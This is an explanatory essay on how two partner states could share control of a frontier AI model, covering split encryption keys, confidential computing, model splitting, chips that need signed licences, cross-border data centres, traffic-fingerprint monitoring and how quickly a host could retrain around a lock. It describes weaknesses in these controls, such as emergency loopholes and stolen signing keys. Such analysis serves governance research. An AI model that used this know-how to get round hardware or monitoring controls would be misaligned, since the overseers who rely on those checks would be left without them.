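Only one curve of this type passes through any three of the points, so three countries together can work out its height at zero, which is the key. For Arden, Calder and Doone, the calculation is 2 × 47 − 2 × 69 + 86 = 42. Two countries can't work it out, because many such curves pass through their two points and each gives a different key. A real key has about 77 digits, and actual systems use a form of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing about the key.

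Any three of the five shares unlock the model, so this arrangement enforces a majority vote and gives no country a veto. Arden, Calder and Doone, for example, can unlock it without Brill, as can three other groups of three. The partners could give every country a veto by requiring all five shares, but then losing one share would lock the model permanently. To give Brill a veto, they could encrypt the weights twice, once with a key that only Brill holds and once with a key that the other four share.

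A split key protects the model's weights only while they are stored. A computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and if Arden controls that computer and obtains a readable copy, it no longer needs Brill's share of the key. The weights therefore also need protection while the model is running. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes a set of techniques called confidential computing that is meant to provide this. The hardware encrypts its own memory, restricts what data can leave, and produces a signed proof of which program it is running. Brill could then release its share only to machines that proved they were running the agreed software with its filters on, which would let it consent to a configuration as well as a model.

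The protection also has to be in place before training begins, because the weights first appear on the training machines. It must also cover fine-tuning, as *AI Security Priorities* points out.

Key splitting is a standard cryptographic technique, and AI chips with some confidential computing features are on sale. But *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) noted that these features did not yet cover jobs that run across several AI chips, as frontier models do. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would add this. Joint control of a frontier model through these techniques is still only a design. With this design, Arden and Brill would not have to trust each other with the key, but both would have to trust the chip maker, because its signature is Brill's only evidence that the machine is what it seems to be.

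Another approach is to split the model itself, so that each partner keeps a different part of the weights and the two have to run their parts together to get an answer. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests this for groups that invest jointly in a model but have different requirements for its training. With split weights, Brill could withdraw at any time, whereas a key share may be useful only once.

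In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018), Martic, Leike and colleagues tested how much extra training it would take to restore a model with a part missing, using image recognition and video games. The difficulty depended more on which part was missing than on how big it was. They concluded that splitting might work where training is very expensive. This is mildly encouraging, but it is weak evidence about a frontier system because their models were tiny by current standards. Cryptographic methods also let partners compute jointly without assembling the weights, but they are far slower, which is why Martic and colleagues looked for an alternative.

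### Chips that need a current licence

The second lock works on the chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version for export controls. A licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's work. A regulator signs the file with a secret key. The chip checks that the signature is valid, that the licence is for this chip and that it is unused, then counts down the allowed cycles as it runs. When none are left, the chip stops until somebody supplies a new licence.

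Petrie suggests that several regulators, or a fraction such as two-thirds of them, might have to sign each licence, to limit the damage if someone steals one regulator's key. If the chips accepted only licences signed by both partners, Brill could stop them by not signing. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at two billion cycles a second would use that up in just under six days, so Arden's machines would stop within a week of Brill's refusal.

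This veto is strong but blunt, because Petrie's design turns chips on or off regardless of what they are doing. If Brill objected to a release on 1 June, it could stop the release only by also stopping research, safety testing and service to every existing customer, including its own. Arden would know that Brill would hesitate to use such a veto over anything short of a crisis.

Petrie and colleagues propose a more selective device. A second processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, and a sealed enclosure around both would erase their secrets if anyone tampered with it. The second processor could enforce rules about what the chip does, such as allowing a model to run only on approved machines with certain safeguards, or requiring several states' approval for a large training run. A quorum of states could set the rules. Chips would have to install an update regularly,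 perhaps every three months, or stop working. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion report, describes a design in which the rules would change only if enough of the stakeholders named in advance authorised it, which is close to a consent clause enforced by hardware. Different changes could need different stakeholders.

None of this is available to buy. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms on a scale from deployable to speculative and found that those a treaty would need most, such as reliably counting a chip's operations, are the least mature. One design would take up less than 1% of the space on an Nvidia H100, but Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*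 (2026) likewise describes the enforcement mechanisms as "largely policy proposals rather than buildable microarchitecture". In 2024, Petrie thought that a robust version in firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip, might take only six months. Petrie may have been right about the engineering, but the main chip makers have had little reason to build it.

In 2026 Nvidia has a tool that checks where its chips are, but the tool does not require anyone's permission before a chip can compute. On 30 November Nvidia told specialised cloud companies outside the United States that they must use the tool, Fleet Intelligence, which verifies the identity and location of its products for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location partly from signal delays, according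 to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*.

Congress was also considering the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on the location of exported chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (interview relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Although Foster had nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, his account is a reason to treat industry claims that tracking is infeasible with some caution.

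Licensed chips would require considerable trust in the manufacturer. Petrie thinks chip makers have a conflict of interest and should not decide who gets a licence, but the makers would still write and sign the firmware. If Arden were the United States, Brill would be relying on an American company to build a lock against the American government. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose publishing the whole design and letting every party monitor the supply chain. Arden would need the same access, since it would worry about a hidden switch that Brill could use.

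### Data centres in two territories

The third arrangement needs less new technology. The partners put half the chips in Arden and half in Brill, so each can cut the power to its own half. This would let Brill shrink the project but not stop it, as in the milder version of Forethought's plan. Brill would have a veto only if neither site could operate without the other.

Training one model across a border, however, would be hard to reconcile with the best current advice on protecting weights from theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for withstanding attacks by the most capable states, would require weights to be kept in isolated networks, each inside a single building. A developer could have several of these networks in different places but could not connect them directly, and large transfers would travel on encrypted physical media. The standard lists training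 across several sites as an open question.

Verification could help even where each partner has its own copy of the model. Monitoring would let Brill find out if Arden used the model internally without consent, though it wouldn't stop Arden from doing so.

Cloud companies already record chip-hours, power use and network traffic for billing, and Ansari rates this method as deployable now. Software trained on such signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has tested it systematically against an operator trying to disguise the work. Ansari also notes that the EU, the US and Britain have relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical check.

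*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a check that would reveal less to the inspector. Equipment at the edge of the data centre records a short, timestamped fingerprint of all traffic in and out. Arden declares what work it has done, and Brill can later pick any period and ask Arden to show that the declared work matches the fingerprints. If it does, Brill knows that no undeclared work used those connections, and neither side has had to trust a processor that the other controls. Arden and Brill would still need a rule on which work is allowed.

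*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends using data centres that do only AI work, so that measurements of power draw are informative, and keeping them off sensitive military sites, where inspectors might see other secrets. It estimates that separating AI from other computing would take one or two years. Inspections should also come at short notice. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, reasonably complains in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the American bill requires only "periodic" inspections.

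Arden would have to trust Brill's inspectors not to steal its methods, and Brill would have to trust that Arden had declared all its data centres. Such declarations have become harder to verify as training has become cheaper.

### Training the model again

A host partner that cannot unlock the joint model may be able to train another one. If it has the data, the staff and enough chips, it needs only time, and a rough calculation gives an estimate of how much.

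Suppose the model took 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and Arden has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they run at 40% of capacity. Together they would do 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations would then take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $140 million, which is not much for a government.

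If anything, 10^26 is high for many current models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic's strongest models may have needed more. A run of 3 × 10^26 would take 87 days.

The delay also shrinks as methods improve. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* defines software progress as needing less compute to reach the same level of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. If it continued at that rate, and Arden had the new methods, matching today's model would take this long:

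| Arden's chips | Starting now | Starting in one year | Starting in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 5 days | 19 hours |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 48 days | 8 days |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 16 months | 80 days |

By then the model would also be out of date, so Arden might not want it. But within two years, almost anyone with a mid-sized data centre would be able to get past a lock that only the largest developers can get past now.

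The sum covers only one successful run. Developers run many experiments first, and large runs sometimes fail. They also have to collect and clean the data, and a new model needs its own safety tests because retraining does not produce an identical copy. Engineers who have done this before know which settings work, and that knowledge is much harder to value. If half of those engineers worked for Brill and have gone home, Arden could lose months.

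According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's figure includes the computing for post-training, the refinement after the main run. It does not include the work of designing the tasks and feedback, which can make a large difference. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same results after the main run but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capability.

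A lock on the weights would probably delay a host that kept its team and its notes by several months, rather than 29 days. That might be just enough in the original example, where Brill wanted three more months of testing. It would not be enough to enforce a permanent objection, or even a delay as long as Germany's over the Eurofighter.

A lock on the chips would work better, because Arden would need Brill's signature for the new training run as well. That works only if Arden has no other large stock of chips. Otherwise, the licences would also have to cover Arden's companies and laboratories outside the joint project, a far bigger concession than sharing control of one model. The same forum post raises the concern that cheap training could weaken agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter, replied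 that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, and that the best models may still need a lot.

### Security flaws, emergencies and sovereignty

A lock adds parts to a system, and any of them may have flaws. A fault in the licensing software could stop every chip in the project at once, and a stolen signing key could give an outsider control of them. Supporters mostly reply that the lock doesn't have to be perfect. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which favours requiring periodic authorisation for chips, says firmware features "are not intended to achieve perfect security". Ansari argues that the standard should be evidence of tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than absolute protection.

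That standard suits partners who value their relationship, because Arden would suffer politically if Brill caught it breaking a seal. It also suits any deployment that Arden can still stop after Brill complains, but it is much less useful against a release of the weights.

Licensing is harder in an emergency. If a hostile state were attacking Arden's power grid, Arden might need the model within minutes, and the official in Brill who signs licences might be unreachable. The partners could sign licences for defensive uses in advance, or let a short emergency licence run until both sides can talk. Petrie and colleagues provide for "irrevocably allowed workloads", a category of computing that would remain permitted. But if Arden alone decides what counts as an emergency, it has a loophole in Brill's veto, much like the one that the words "in an emergency" left in the 1952 formula on British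 airfields. A strict time limit and an automatic record of what Arden ran would at least narrow the loophole.

Sovereignty is another problem, because Arden would be giving a foreign government the power to switch off machines on its own soil, perhaps including machines that its hospitals and armed forces had come to depend on. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to governing AI through hardware is adoption, not technical feasibility, and that the most immediate question is why leading AI nations would accept verification inside their chips. It suggests starting with subsidised pilot projects in health, farming and education, where political resistance is lowest. This might spread the technology among countries that buy chips, but it gives a leading AI nation little reason to accept verification.

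A better reply is that a lock can help Arden secure Brill's contribution. Brill may refuse to provide money, chips or engineers in exchange for a promise alone, and a lock makes the promise hard to break. The lock can also bind both partners, which would give Arden a veto over any copy in Brill. These benefits matter more the more Arden needs Brill, and it will probably need Brill most before the first training run. But by Ansari's estimate the hardware is years away, and the window in which a few manufacturers could build it into most of the world's chips is narrowing.
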